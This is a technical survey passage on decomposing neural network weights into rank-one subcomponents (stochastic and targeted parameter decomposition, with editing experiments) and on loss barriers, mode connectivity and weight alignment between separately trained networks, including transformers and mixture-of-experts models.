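*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) identifies three faults in this method. Each piece takes as much memory as the whole network. Researchers have to choose k in advance, and the method works only for a narrow range of settings. Gradients often poorly predict the effect of removing a piece, for example when a unit's effect has already levelled off.

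The new version replaced whole-network pieces with parameter subcomponents, which are rank-one pieces of individual weight matrices and need much less memory. A later study used 38,912 subcomponents for a model with about 28 million weights outside its token embeddings. Storing them takes about 121 million numbers, while storing the same number of whole-network pieces would take more than a trillion. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition.

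Instead of relying on gradients and a fixed k, the stochastic method trains small networks to predict each subcomponent's causal importance g on each input, from 0 for removable to 1 for essential. During training it multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent always stays in full. If g is 0, any fraction of it may remain. One part of the training objective keeps the output close to the original, and another pushes every g towards 0. A subcomponent should therefore keep a high g only if removing it does damage. Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the mechanisms of all the earlier toy networks and of two harder ones.

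#### Searching for the worst removal

Removing subcomponents at random tests the average combination of removals, but the worst combination can do far more damage. Suppose 100 unneeded subcomponents each shift an output by 0.01, half of them up and half down. The shifts cancel when all the subcomponents are present, and typically total about 0.03 when a random fraction of each is removed. Removing the 50 that push down shifts the output by 0.5.

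The adversarial version, which *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* introduced in April 2026, therefore also searches for the permitted removals that change the output most and trains the decomposition to withstand them. This search exposes faults that random removal missed. But it can also be too strict, because a real network with many circuits in superposition would have small, unrelated contributions like those in the example. To evaluate a decomposition, the researchers make the search use the same removals for a whole batch of texts, so that it can't rely on accidental noise in any one text.

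Two unrelated mechanisms can share one rank-one matrix, and the earlier objective did not favor separating them. The adversarial version also addresses this fault, by adding a penalty that is larger for one subcomponent needed on half of all tokens than for two subcomponents combined that are each needed on a quarter.

### A language model in 10,000 pieces

The researchers applied the adversarial method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. After training, 9,972 of the available subcomponents were in use, and the network needed an average of 205 of them, or about 2 per cent, for each token.

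The original model had a loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with every subcomponent present, 2.84 with random fractions of the unneeded ones removed, and 2.94 with only the needed ones kept. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after 11.8 per cent of its training compute, so the short descriptions leave out a fair amount of what it had learned.

Worst-case removal did much more damage. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so the two longest searches made the predictions worse than uniform guessing by removing only subcomponents labelled as unneeded. The third condition therefore holds for most removals a researcher might try, but not all. The researchers don't want complete robustness, for the reason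 above, but they think a much higher level is possible and don't know how much is enough.

#### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder is a separate network that imitates an MLP layer with only a few of its many units active at a time. With each method's standard training objective, the subcomponents raised the model's loss less than transcoders with the same number of active parts did. This comparison gives the subcomponents an advantage, because their objective is based on the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to match each layer separately.

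When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, the subcomponents' advantage disappeared. Transcoders with 16 active units per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for the subcomponents. But these transcoders were trained on the original model's activations, and when their inputs contained errors from earlier transcoders, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. The subcomponents raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every setting. They are less accurate than the best transcoders, but their accuracy depends less on the test conditions, probably because they are parts of the original weights, while transcoders replace those weights.

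#### Attention spread over several heads

A subcomponent of an attention matrix can span all the heads in a layer, so the method doesn't assume that each head has a separate function. In the model's second layer, which has six heads, the network needed one query subcomponent on 96.7 per cent of tokens and one key subcomponent on 99.8 per cent. Together they produce high attention scores between nearby tokens in several heads. Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had strongly attended to them. Ablating any other query subcomponent had no visible effect on this pattern. One head in the layer would pass the usual test for a "previous-token head", but other heads also contribute to the attention to recent tokens.

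The same query subcomponent also works with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to the last such boundary, at a different distance in each head.

A third example shows that a subcomponent can be active without being needed. One query subcomponent responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It responds strongly in both "she is" and "there is", but it is usually needed only when the verb follows a word such as "it" or "there", which activates matching key subcomponents. "She" does not activate these keys, so removing the query subcomponent in "she is" has little effect on the output.

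The researchers also traced how the model closes an angle bracket after "< u , v". A set of 14 subcomponents predicted the bracket correctly when everything else was removed, but failed completely when the removal was adversarial. A fuller circuit, with everything outside it removed, still gave the bracket a probability of about 1 after losing the subcomponents that carry the second layer's attention output. But ablating those subcomponents in the original model lowered the probability from 0.547 to 0.015. A circuit that works in isolation may therefore be a poor guide to what the full network depends on.

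#### An edit by hand

If a subcomponent is a working part of the network, changing its output should have a predictable effect. The researchers chose one that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, but not to colons elsewhere. They replaced its output direction with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face.

The edit worked. The researchers compared it with low-rank adaptation, a standard method that trains a small correction to a weight matrix. With 10 training examples, this correction disturbed the text around emoticons less than the hand edit did but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less than the hand edit did. The researchers describe their example as cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents.

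### Decomposing only the part of interest

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, even at this size. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (July 2026), Vigouroux and Sharkey proposed a version that decomposes only what the network uses on chosen inputs.

Running the older method on those inputs alone doesn't work well, because the inputs don't determine how the subcomponents should behave elsewhere. In the two-task network, training on the first task alone would leave the response to (1, −1) arbitrary. The targeted method therefore also trains on ordinary text, and it keeps the part of each matrix that it doesn't decompose as a single remainder. On the chosen inputs, the subcomponents must reproduce the output no matter how much of the remainder is removed. On ordinary text, the remainder stays in place and the objective discourages the subcomponents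 from interfering.

Vigouroux and Sharkey extracted the four-layer model's subcomponents that process CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. This took about 7 per cent of the compute of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made of only these subcomponents had a KL divergence from the original model of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested. In English, it tended to repeat "the". They also found subcomponents that respond to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Ablating some of the CSS-specific subcomponents in the full model worsened its predictions on CSS and left its predictions on other languages unchanged.

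A stricter test used a 12-layer model that completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", two standard lines of Python code. Ablating the subcomponents specific to one line erased that completion with almost no effect on other text. The researchers then swapped the output directions of two subcomponents and left their input directions unchanged. The model completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np". Its predictions on most other text hardly changed, including where it predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons.

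The swap is good evidence that these subcomponents do what they appear to do, since the training objective never rewarded it. However, the researchers tried it on only two pairs of subcomponents, both picked in advance. They also note that short memorised sequences are easy to edit, and that more general knowledge will probably be harder.

### Do the pieces belong to the network or to the method?

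Architectural symmetries don't affect the three conditions. If we mix a head's query channels with an invertible matrix and its key channels with the matching inverse, each query subcomponent still has rank one and responds to the same input direction. Removing any set of subcomponents then gives the same attention scores as it would without the mixing. The same reasoning applies to rescaling ReLU units and rotating the residual stream. A valid decomposition of one network therefore becomes a valid decomposition of any equivalent copy.

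Some quantities used in training do depend on which of the equivalent networks is decomposed. The attribution-based method measured simplicity by singular values, which can change when units are rescaled, although rank can't. The later full decompositions penalise the squared size of any weights that the subcomponents don't cover, and rescaling changes this too. Training a decomposition on two equivalent networks could therefore give different results.

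Symmetry can also mislead the search within a single network. Suppose a query and a key are both (1, 0), so their score is 1. Subcomponents that change both to (0, 1) give the same score, even though they don't match the original weights. The methods detect this by mixing subcomponents with original weights, since the new query (0, 1) and the old key (1, 0) have a score of 0. But Vigouroux and Sharkey found that the output directions of query and key subcomponents still varied more between training runs than other directions did, which suggests that mixing doesn't fully remove the mismatch.

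#### Different runs, different pieces

If each network had exactly one correct decomposition, runs from different random starts should find it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* tests this by matching each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run. A cosine similarity of 1 means two directions are identical.

| What the runs learned | Average best match |
|---|---|
| Input directions of subcomponents | 0.52 |
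| Output directions of subcomponents | 0.48 |
| Whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Whole subcomponents before training | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoders, standard training | 0.81 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 |

The agreement is far above chance but much too low to indicate a unique answer. For comparison, two targeted runs on the numpy and pandas lines agreed closely, especially on input directions.

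Some of the variation is harmless. If a mechanism has rank two and the network always uses both parts together, only their sum matters. For example, the 2×2 identity matrix is the sum of the projections onto the two coordinate axes, but also of the projections onto (1, 1) and (1, −1). Grouping subcomponents into larger pieces should remove this ambiguity, but grouped pieces from different runs still had an average best match of only 0.32. Incomplete training may explain some of the remaining mismatch. The researchers also suspect that a network may have a whole space of equally good decompositions, in which case no amount of training could make the runs match.

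The size of the pieces also depends on the data. On the four-layer model, the targeted method needed 77 subcomponents to handle the numpy and pandas lines, but the same lines activated at least 1,708 in the full decomposition. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that the method can merge two mechanisms that always act together on the chosen inputs. A list of subcomponents therefore describes the model at a level of detail that depends partly on the choice of inputs.

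However, when the researchers gave the full decomposition between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents, it always used 6,500 to 7,000, not counting the rarest. Transcoders used nearly all the units available, often by splitting one feature into several. Together with the swapped completions, the decomposition's stable count suggests that the network's structure constrains the pieces. But the researchers chose to look for rank-one pieces and chose how to penalise frequent use. They call these choices proxies for computational simplicity and have no reason to think they are the best ones. Lee Sharkey also co-wrote all four versions, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

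#### Backups that disappear

The pressure to use few pieces can also hide parts that exist. In the earlier model a + b − ab, with both weights trained to 1, either weight alone is enough to keep the output at 1. If a decomposition labels a as needed, it can remove any amount of b, because 1 + b − b is always 1. It then satisfies all three conditions while leaving b out, and another run could keep b and leave out a.

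This suggests a way to look for missing backups, since ablating a has no effect in the full model but destroys the output once b is gone. Vigouroux and Sharkey first looked for subcomponents with this pattern in a toy network that they had forced to learn the same copying task in two layers, where the decomposition had missed many of the redundant parts. The test found signs of missing backups for CSS, but none for the numpy and pandas lines. It covers only a small fraction of subcomponents, because it works only on those that can be ablated with almost no damage to the full model. A missed backup could leave a fact in place when someone tries to delete it from a model.

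## When are separately trained networks joined by a low-loss path?

The methods above examine one trained network at a time. Training the same architecture again from a different random start produces different weights. Part of the distance between the two sets of weights comes from architectural symmetries, and part from differences in what the networks have learned. Researchers can study both by moving gradually from one set to the other and measuring the loss along the way.

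### Loss barriers

On the straight path between weights θ_A and θ_B, each intermediate network has weights (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B, where t runs from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the greatest rise in loss along the path, relative to the loss at the two ends:

max_t { L((1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B) − [(1 − t)L(θ_A) + tL(θ_B)] }.

Some papers instead subtract the plain average of the two end losses, which makes little difference when those losses are similar. Researchers call the solutions that training finds "modes". Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the straight path between them has almost no barrier. "Mode connectivity" also allows curved paths.

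A barrier alone is no evidence that two networks have learned different things, because even two copies of one network can have a barrier between them. The two-unit network from earlier, 3·ReLU(2x − 2) + 2·ReLU(−x + 4), computes the same function when its units are swapped. Halfway between the original and the swapped copy, both units have incoming weight 0.5, bias 1 and outgoing weight 2.5, so the network computes 5·ReLU(0.5x + 1). At x = 0, 3 and 5 it outputs 5, 12.5 and 17.5, while the original and the swapped copy both output 8, 14 and 24.

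### Curves around the barrier

In *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) recounts how, in 2018, two groups found low-loss paths between separately trained networks. Researchers had long pictured the minima of a network's loss as isolated valleys. Garipov and colleagues trained paths between networks and found that two straight segments were enough to keep accuracy high. Draxler and colleagues found paths along which both training and test loss were essentially flat.

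*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that continuous symmetries produce some curves of this kind without any training. The simplest case is rescaling. If the scale of unit A differs by a factor of 100 between two copies of the two-unit network, we rescale it by 100^t at a fraction t of the way along the curve. More generally, if a symmetry g turns the first network into the second and has a logarithm, then applying exp(t log g) to the first network for t from 0 to 1 traces a curve of constant loss.

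Some equivalent copies lie on separate pieces of the minimum that no such curve can join. If two layers of width one must satisfy w₂w₁ = 1, the weights are either both positive or both negative, and a path between these two branches would have to pass through a zero weight, which violates the constraint. For l square matrices multiplied together, with data that require every matrix to be invertible, Zhao and colleagues prove that the minimum has 2^(l−1) separate pieces, whatever the width. The pieces differ in the signs of the matrices' determinants. Swapping two units in a hidden layer flips the signs for the matrices on either side of it, so if the layers are at least two units wide, reordering units can move any solution onto the same piece as any other.

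The architecture also affects the number of pieces. For three layers of width one, the solutions of w₃w₂w₁ = 1 form four pieces. Adding a connection that skips the first two layers changes the condition to w₃(w₂w₁ + 1) = 1. Each pair of w₁ and w₂ then determines w₃, unless their product is −1. Removing the curve w₂w₁ = −1 from the plane leaves three pieces, so the solutions also form three pieces.

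Exact symmetries only connect networks that compute the same function, and separately trained networks rarely do. Zhao and colleagues partly address this with approximate symmetries. In a two-layer network, they transform the first layer's weights with an invertible matrix, then refit the second layer to keep the outputs as close as possible to the originals. The loss along the resulting curves was consistently lower than along the straight line between the same endpoints. But a network with millions of weights has many possible paths around a loss barrier, so a low-loss curve is weaker evidence than a low-loss straight line that two solutions are alike.

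### Putting the units in the same order

In 2020, Frankle and colleagues studied when the loss stays low along a straight path between two networks. They partly trained a network, made two copies, and continued training each on the data in a different order. For standard image classifiers, the copies were linearly connected if they had shared even a short early period of training. That shared training had already determined much of what each unit does. This is also why practitioners can often average the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one model.

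Networks trained from different random starts don't share a common ordering of their units. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most solutions found by ordinary training could still be joined by a straight low-loss path once their units were suitably reordered. If so, most of the seemingly separate low-loss regions would be copies of one region.

*Git Re-Basin*, by Ainsworth and colleagues, turned the conjecture into a practical method in 2022. Its simplest version, weight matching, needs no data. It compares each unit in one network with each unit in the other, scoring each pair by multiplying their corresponding weights and adding up the products. It then chooses the one-to-one matching with the highest total score.

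Suppose a second network, with units C and D, has learned nearly the same function as our two-unit network. The lists give each unit's incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight, and the table gives the scores.

| | C (−1.1, 4.2, 1.9) | D (1.9, −2, 3.1) |
|---|---|---|
| A (2, −2, 3) | −4.9 | 17.1 |
| B (−1, 4, 2) | 21.7 | −3.7 |

Pairing A with C and B with D scores −8.6, and the other pairing scores 38.8, so the method swaps C and D. At x = 5, the two networks output 24 and 23.25. Averaging their weights without the swap gives a network that outputs 16.5, while averaging after the swap gives one that outputs 23.6.

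In a deep network, the best order for one layer's units depends on the order of units in the neighbouring layers. Finding the best orders for all layers together is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known, and Ainsworth and colleagues solve for one layer at a time. Another version of their method pairs units that respond similarly to the same data.

Reordering neurons worked for image classifiers, but mostly very wide ones. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that on CIFAR-10 it reduced the loss barrier enough only when ResNet-20 was 32 times its usual width and VGG-16 was four times its usual width.

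### How high a barrier between equal networks can be

Reordering can't correct a difference in scale. If the second network is a copy of the first in which unit A has been rescaled by k, then halfway along the straight path A's contribution is too large by a factor of

(1 + k)(1 + 1/k)/4 = (2 + k + 1/k)/4.

For k = 2 this is 1.125. For k = 100 it is about 25.5, so A contributes about 306 instead of 12 at x = 3. We can make the barrier as high as we like by increasing k, even though both ends compute the same function and a curve of constant loss joins them. Zhao and colleagues prove this for any network with such a rescaling symmetry between its last two layers, provided it can fit the data perfectly and the target outputs aren't all zero. Under a further condition, the barrier stays unbounded even after the best reordering of the units between those layers.

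Trained networks seldom look like this, partly because weight decay and gradient noise push them towards balanced weights. The same paper proves that the barrier between rescaled copies is bounded if the weights are bounded. It also shows that if a curve of constant loss has curvature at most κ and its ends are a distance d apart, the straight line between them stays within about κd²/8 of the low-loss set, as long as κd is small. Halving the distance between two networks cuts this bound to a quarter, so there is some reason to expect that bringing their weights closer together will lower the barrier.

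The theorem also means that the raw barrier between two networks is not very informative, since it depends on which equivalent copies training happened to produce. The lowest barrier over all equivalent copies is more meaningful. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, and any alignment researchers find gives only an upper bound on it.

### Why transformers need more than reordering

The residual stream of a transformer can be rotated freely, and reordering its coordinates cannot undo a general rotation. Suppose one network writes a signal into a two-dimensional stream along (1, 0) and reads it back along the same direction, while another uses (0.71, 0.71) for both. Ignoring normalisation, each network reads back the signal at full strength. Averaging their weights gives a network that writes and reads along (0.85, 0.35), which returns only 0.85² + 0.35² = 0.85 of the signal. Swapping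 the second network's two coordinates changes nothing, because they are equal, but rotating its stream by 45 degrees makes the networks identical. If the second network had used (−1, 0) instead, the average would have lost the signal completely.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* aligns two trained networks in two stages. The first is weight matching, extended to rotate the residual stream and to pair up attention heads by comparing their query–key and value–output products, which don't change under mixing inside a head. The second, "learned matching", refines this alignment. Each step picks a point near the middle of the straight path between the networks, measures the task loss there on a batch of data, and adjusts the symmetry transformation of one network to lower that loss. Only the transformation is trained, so the transformed network always computes the same function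 as the original.

| Barrier | Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | Small GPT-2-style models |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, with only reorderings of the stream | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, with rotations | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The vision transformers had no measurable loss barrier when the alignment included rotations. Without rotations, learning the alignment was no better than weight matching. Learning barely changed which heads and hidden units were paired, and mainly adjusted the rotation, usually by less than 45 degrees. Weight matching had apparently paired the right heads and units but aligned the residual stream imprecisely.

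These were small models with six layers. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) applies the idea to public models with up to 7 billion parameters. Its method also learns the invertible mixing inside each attention head, and it transforms both networks instead of one. In each Pythia pair, one model was trained on the Pile and the other on a version with duplicates removed.

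| Barrier | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1B | ViT-Large | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 6.28 | 4.60 | 6.47 | 8.10 |
| Weight matching | 6.04 | 4.75 | 6.48 | – |
| Earlier learned matching | 0.39 | 0.42 | 1.23 | – |
| Li and Shen's version, one network transformed | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.71 | – |
| Li and Shen's version, both transformed | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 1.53 |

A loss barrier of 4.60 multiplies a language model's perplexity by about 100, while a barrier of 0.23 multiplies it by 1.26. For ViT-Large, a vision transformer, ImageNet accuracy stayed at or above 69.4 per cent along the aligned path, and the networks at its two ends scored 85.8 and 83.0 per cent. Accuracy fell to chance level along the unaligned path.

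Weight matching barely changed the loss barrier for these models, and it slightly raised the barrier for Pythia-1B. Yet learned matching, starting from the weight-matching solution, removed most of the barrier. At this scale, the distance between two sets of weights seems to be a poor predictor of the loss along the path between them.

When Li and Shen left out the symmetries inside attention heads, the barrier for Pythia-160M rose from 0.18 to 0.37. The whole increase came from leaving out the value–output mixing, and leaving out only the query–key mixing had no effect. In a medium-sized vision transformer, including both kinds of mixing lowered the barrier. The difference may be due to Pythia's rotary position encoding, which restricts the query–key mixing.

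### What a successful alignment shows

Learned matching uses only exact symmetries, so a low barrier after matching proves that a good alignment exists. For Pythia-1B, nearly all of the original barrier came from which of its equivalent sets of weights each network happened to have. Two networks whose individual weights look unrelated can therefore have a great deal in common after matching accounts for these symmetries.

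A high barrier proves much less, because the search may have missed a better alignment. Li and Shen supply a clear case. They prove that transforming both networks adds no freedom. Suppose the value matrices of two matching heads are V_A and V_B, and we mix their channels with invertible matrices M and N. The average along the path is then

(1 − t)V_A·M + tV_B·N = [(1 − t)V_A + tV_B·NM⁻¹]·M.

The bracket is the path that transforms only the second head, by NM⁻¹, and the output matrices cancel the final M. Every path with two transformations therefore has an equivalent with one. The one-sided search could also have found the better alignment, with a barrier of 0.23, but it stopped at 0.28. Changing only how the search represented its starting point had an even larger effect for Pythia-160M, where two one-sided searches that began from the same path ended with barriers of 0.27 and 0.41.

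The result for OLMo-7B is hard to interpret. Size alone doesn't explain it, since Pythia-6.9B reached 0.18 after the same number of search steps. Different training data don't seem to be enough to explain it either, since two 1.8-billion-parameter models reached 0.55 although one was trained on the Pile and the other on filtered educational web pages. The OLMo models may have learned less similar solutions, or their loss landscape may be harder to search. The OLMo search also used a lower learning rate.

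Low barriers in language models also need caution, because the search can do more than align the networks. For Pythia-1B, the rotation of the residual stream and the value–output mixing alone have over 10 million adjustable numbers, and the search fitted them on about 400 million tokens of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A tenth of the way along the aligned path, perplexity on WikiText was 12.99, compared with 17.69 at the nearer end. The end networks can't improve, since symmetries preserve their functions, but the networks between them can adapt to Wikipedia's style. ViT-Large, whose search used the same kind of images as its training, gained only 0.07 percentage points of accuracy at the corresponding place. Pythia-1B's loss rises by 0.54 from its dip towards the middle of the path, more than twice the reported barrier, which is measured from the ends.

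Results on other tasks confirm that the merged models lose abilities that the barrier doesn't measure. On SciQ, a set of science questions, an original Pythia-1B answered 83.9 per cent correctly, an aligned merged model 64.4 per cent and an unaligned one 35.5 per cent. On PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical situations, the original scored 71.0 per cent and the aligned merged model 56.4 per cent, not far above guessing. Li and Shen list this as a limitation and suggest that a longer search might help. So far, the evidence for a shared low-loss region in large language models is specific to one kind of text.

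### Wide networks that need no alignment

The conjecture about reordering suggests that width helps because a wider layer has more possible orders, so a good one is more likely to exist. Ito and colleagues found that sufficiently wide networks don't need reordering. When they averaged separately trained image classifiers without it, accuracy approached that of the originals as width grew. For VGG-11 at 16 times its usual width, the averaged network lost 1.3 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 without reordering and 7.0 with it. For ResNet-20 at 32 times its usual width, the losses were 2.7 and 5.1. Each figure is the mean of only three merges, and the results varied considerably, but even random reorderings left accuracy high.

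The explanation is that the two networks hardly use the same units. Suppose a layer has two units, and one network uses only the first, computing 3·ReLU(2x − 2), while another uses only the second, computing 2·ReLU(−x + 4). All their other weights are zero. Averaging the weights halves both the incoming and the outgoing weights of each unit, which gives

¼·3·ReLU(2x − 2) + ¼·2·ReLU(−x + 4).

The merged network runs both computations side by side and adds a quarter of each result. With L layers of weights, the factor is (1/2)^L, unless normalisation restores the scale. Shrinking all of a classifier's outputs by the same factor doesn't change which class scores highest, but it makes the predictions less confident and so raises the loss. Ito and colleagues therefore multiplied the outputs by a constant, fitted on a fifth of the test data, before measuring the loss. The barrier nearly disappeared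 only after this correction, so without it these networks don't meet the usual definition of linear mode connectivity.

Measurements on the trained networks support the explanation. In wide layers, most units received inputs close to zero, and the strongly active units of two networks overlapped less as width grew. One network's weights also responded only weakly to the other's activations. These results depended on strong weight decay, which leaves each network using few of the available directions. Reducing weight decay from 0.003 to 0.0001 brought the barriers back.

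The redundancy in these networks is spare capacity, which lets the merged model behave like an ensemble of two separate networks. A straight low-loss path between two such networks therefore doesn't mean that their units correspond. The small transformers, by contrast, needed a precise rotation. The experiments cover only simple image datasets and extremely wide networks, so they don't show that large language models have enough spare capacity for the same effect.

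### Experts have to match

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one MLP with several, called experts, and a gate that scores them for each token. In the common sparse version, only the experts with the highest scores run. Reordering the experts along with their gate weights leaves the layer's function unchanged. Adding the same vector to every expert's gate weights also leaves it unchanged, because this shifts all the scores equally and the softmax over them cancels the shift.

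Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, align mixture-of-experts layers in two stages. They first pair the experts of the two networks by comparing either their gate weights, with the average subtracted, or products of each expert's weights that don't depend on the order of its hidden units. They then use ordinary weight matching to align the hidden units within each pair. After alignment, the straight path between the two layers had low loss in vision and language models with two to 16 experts.

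The researchers tried all 24 ways of pairing the four experts in one network with those in the other, reordering the units inside the experts each time. The pairings their method chose ranked between about second and fifth on average, with barriers close to the lowest possible. Bad pairings could be almost as poor as no alignment at all. If the experts had been interchangeable, the pairing wouldn't have mattered, so the result suggests that experts perform different functions and that separate training runs divide those functions among them in similar ways.

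However, alignment is much easier in this setting than for whole transformers, because only the expert layers were trained separately. The rest of the model was a shared pretrained transformer, so both versions of a layer read from and wrote to the same residual stream in the same coordinates, and there was no rotation to undo. Keeping the rest of the model fixed probably also led the experts to take on similar roles.

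### A small peak near each end

A barrier measures only the worst point on a path. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) looked for the best point and found that accuracy often rises slightly just past either end of an aligned path before falling towards the middle. They call this a "mid-interpolation" peak, although it occurs close to the ends of the path.

They trained 100 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of several widths and aligned them in pairs by weight matching. At 16 times the usual width, moving one network's weights a tenth of the way towards the other's raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. The gain was 0.05 points at four times the width and negligible in narrower networks, whose barriers remained large even after alignment. The gain was larger in networks that had not finished training. When they deleted 95 per cent of the weights, which cut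 accuracy from about 94.5 to 74.6 per cent, the gain grew to about 1.5 points.

The direction of the step matters. Without alignment, the same step lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, and a step towards random weights at the same distance changed it by less than 0.01. Kiss and colleagues also added noise to the network's outputs to imitate the peak, but this didn't help. These networks were trained with a weight decay of 0.0001, the weak setting at which Ito and colleagues found large barriers without reordering, so it makes sense that alignment was necessary.

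The other network doesn't seem to contribute its particular answers. On average, the slightly mixed network corrected about 60 of the nearer network's errors on the 10,000 test images. The farther network classified 40.7 of these images correctly, but an unrelated third network did almost as well, with 39.3. Most of the changed predictions moved to the nearer network's own second choice. Kiss and colleagues suggest that the other network acts as a form of informed regularisation. On this reading, aligned networks share some structure, but each also has quirks from its own training run, and a little averaging weakens the quirks more than the shared structure.

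## Does a low-loss path mean that two networks work the same way?

A low-loss path can be a sign that two networks solve a task in the same way, and a barrier can be a sign that they don't, but both inferences depend on the shape of the path and on what "the same way" means.

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) propose a precise definition of what it means for two networks to work the same way. They treat each training example as generated by independent factors, such as an object's shape and its background. An intervention changes one factor and leaves the others alone, for example by putting a cow on a beach. A network is invariant to an intervention if its average loss stays the same when that factor takes random values. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same interventions.

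A network's "mechanism" in this sense is the set of input features it relies on, so two networks that both recognise cows by shape count as similar even if their internal circuits have nothing in common. The definition also ignores how much a network relies on each feature. If one network relies mostly on shape and a little on background, and another does the reverse, they still count as similar because neither is invariant to either feature.

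### Curved paths and straight paths

Lubana and colleagues prove that if a network has enough spare capacity, a continuous low-loss path, possibly curved, joins any two solutions, even mechanistically dissimilar ones. The proof relies on an earlier theorem, which requires some conditions on the activation function and only one more unit per layer than the task needs. The theorem places no condition on which features the solutions use, so a curved low-loss path between two networks is not evidence that they use the same features.

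The second claim is a conjecture that two networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss path joins them, even after applying architectural symmetries. Equivalently, if two networks use the same features, it should always be possible to align them so that the straight line between them has low loss.

The conjecture can't hold for every possible setting of the weights. Two networks from the earlier discussion of ReLU flips show why:

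ReLU(x − 3) + ReLU(−x + 1) and ReLU(−x + 3) + ReLU(x − 1) − 2.

The two networks compute the same function, so they respond identically to every intervention. If we pair the units whose incoming weights have the same sign, the network halfway between the two networks computes |x − 2| − 1. At x = 2 it outputs −1, while both originals output 0. Pairing the units the other way is worse, and no rescaling of the units removes the barrier on inputs from 0 to 4. But these weights were hand-picked, and Lubana and colleagues limit their analysis to solutions that ordinary training finds. Their conjecture is best read as a claim about what training tends to produce, so the experiments are important.

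### Networks with planted cues

To control which features a network used, Lubana and colleagues planted cues in image datasets. In CIFAR-10, they added a 3×3 box whose position depended on the image's class. Such a cue is much easier to learn than the difference between a cat and a dog, so networks trained with it tend to rely on it. Networks trained on images without the box ignore it.

They trained two standard image classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG-13, on images with and without cues, and tested them on four versions of the images: with the cue, without it, with the box in a random position, and with the box kept but the image swapped for one of another class. They measured performance along three kinds of path between a network that used the cue and one that didn't. The first was a quadratic curve trained to have low loss, the second was a straight line, and the third was a straight line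 after reordering one network's units to match the other's activations.

The curves easily joined the two kinds of network at low loss, as the proposition predicts. Loss rose along the straight lines, even after the neurons were reordered. Networks at different points on the curves also responded differently to the altered images, so a path with flat loss on one dataset could pass through networks that behave quite differently on another.

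The barriers that remained after reordering are only limited evidence that the networks relied on different cues. Ito and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, reordering produced low-loss paths only between networks much wider than usual, so a barrier could remain between two ordinary networks that rely on the same cue. In a smaller experiment, Lubana and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on artificial data with two predictive features, one that could be decoded with a single threshold and one that needed several. Straight low-loss paths joined networks that used the same feature, although those using the harder feature had to be reordered first. No such path joined networks that used different features.

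### Fine-tuning that keeps an old habit

Fine-tuning gives a cleaner test on real images, because the two networks share a starting point and their units begin in the same order. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on images with cues, then fine-tuned them on images without any. With a small or medium learning rate, a straight low-loss path usually joined the fine-tuned network to the original, and both still relied on the cue. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between them, and the fine-tuned network no longer relied on the cue. A barrier also appeared when every original training image had contained the cue, because those networks had learned nothing useful about the images themselves and had to change to learn the new task.

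Connectivity-based fine-tuning is based on the idea that if barriers accompany a change of features, creating a barrier on purpose might force such a change. It trains the network on a small set of clean images and adds two terms to the loss. The barrier term picks a random point on the straight line to the original network and pushes the loss on images with cues towards 1 at that point. The invariance term brings the network's average internal representation of each class with the cue closer to its average without the cue.

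The table gives accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The cue was in 60 per cent of the original training images, and fine-tuning used 2,500 clean images. In the last column, accuracy is how often the network predicts the class that the box indicates rather than the class in the picture, so a network that does not use the box should score about 10 per cent or less.

| Method | No cue | With cue | Random cue | Cue kept, image swapped |
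|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |
| The same without the barrier term | 75.8% | 93.0% | 69.3% | 24.4% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network does well on clean images but still bases its answer on the box whenever there is one, so testing it only on clean images would not reveal the problem. Connectivity-based fine-tuning almost removes this reliance on the box with little loss of accuracy. A new network trained on the 2,500 clean images reached only 47.5 per cent accuracy.

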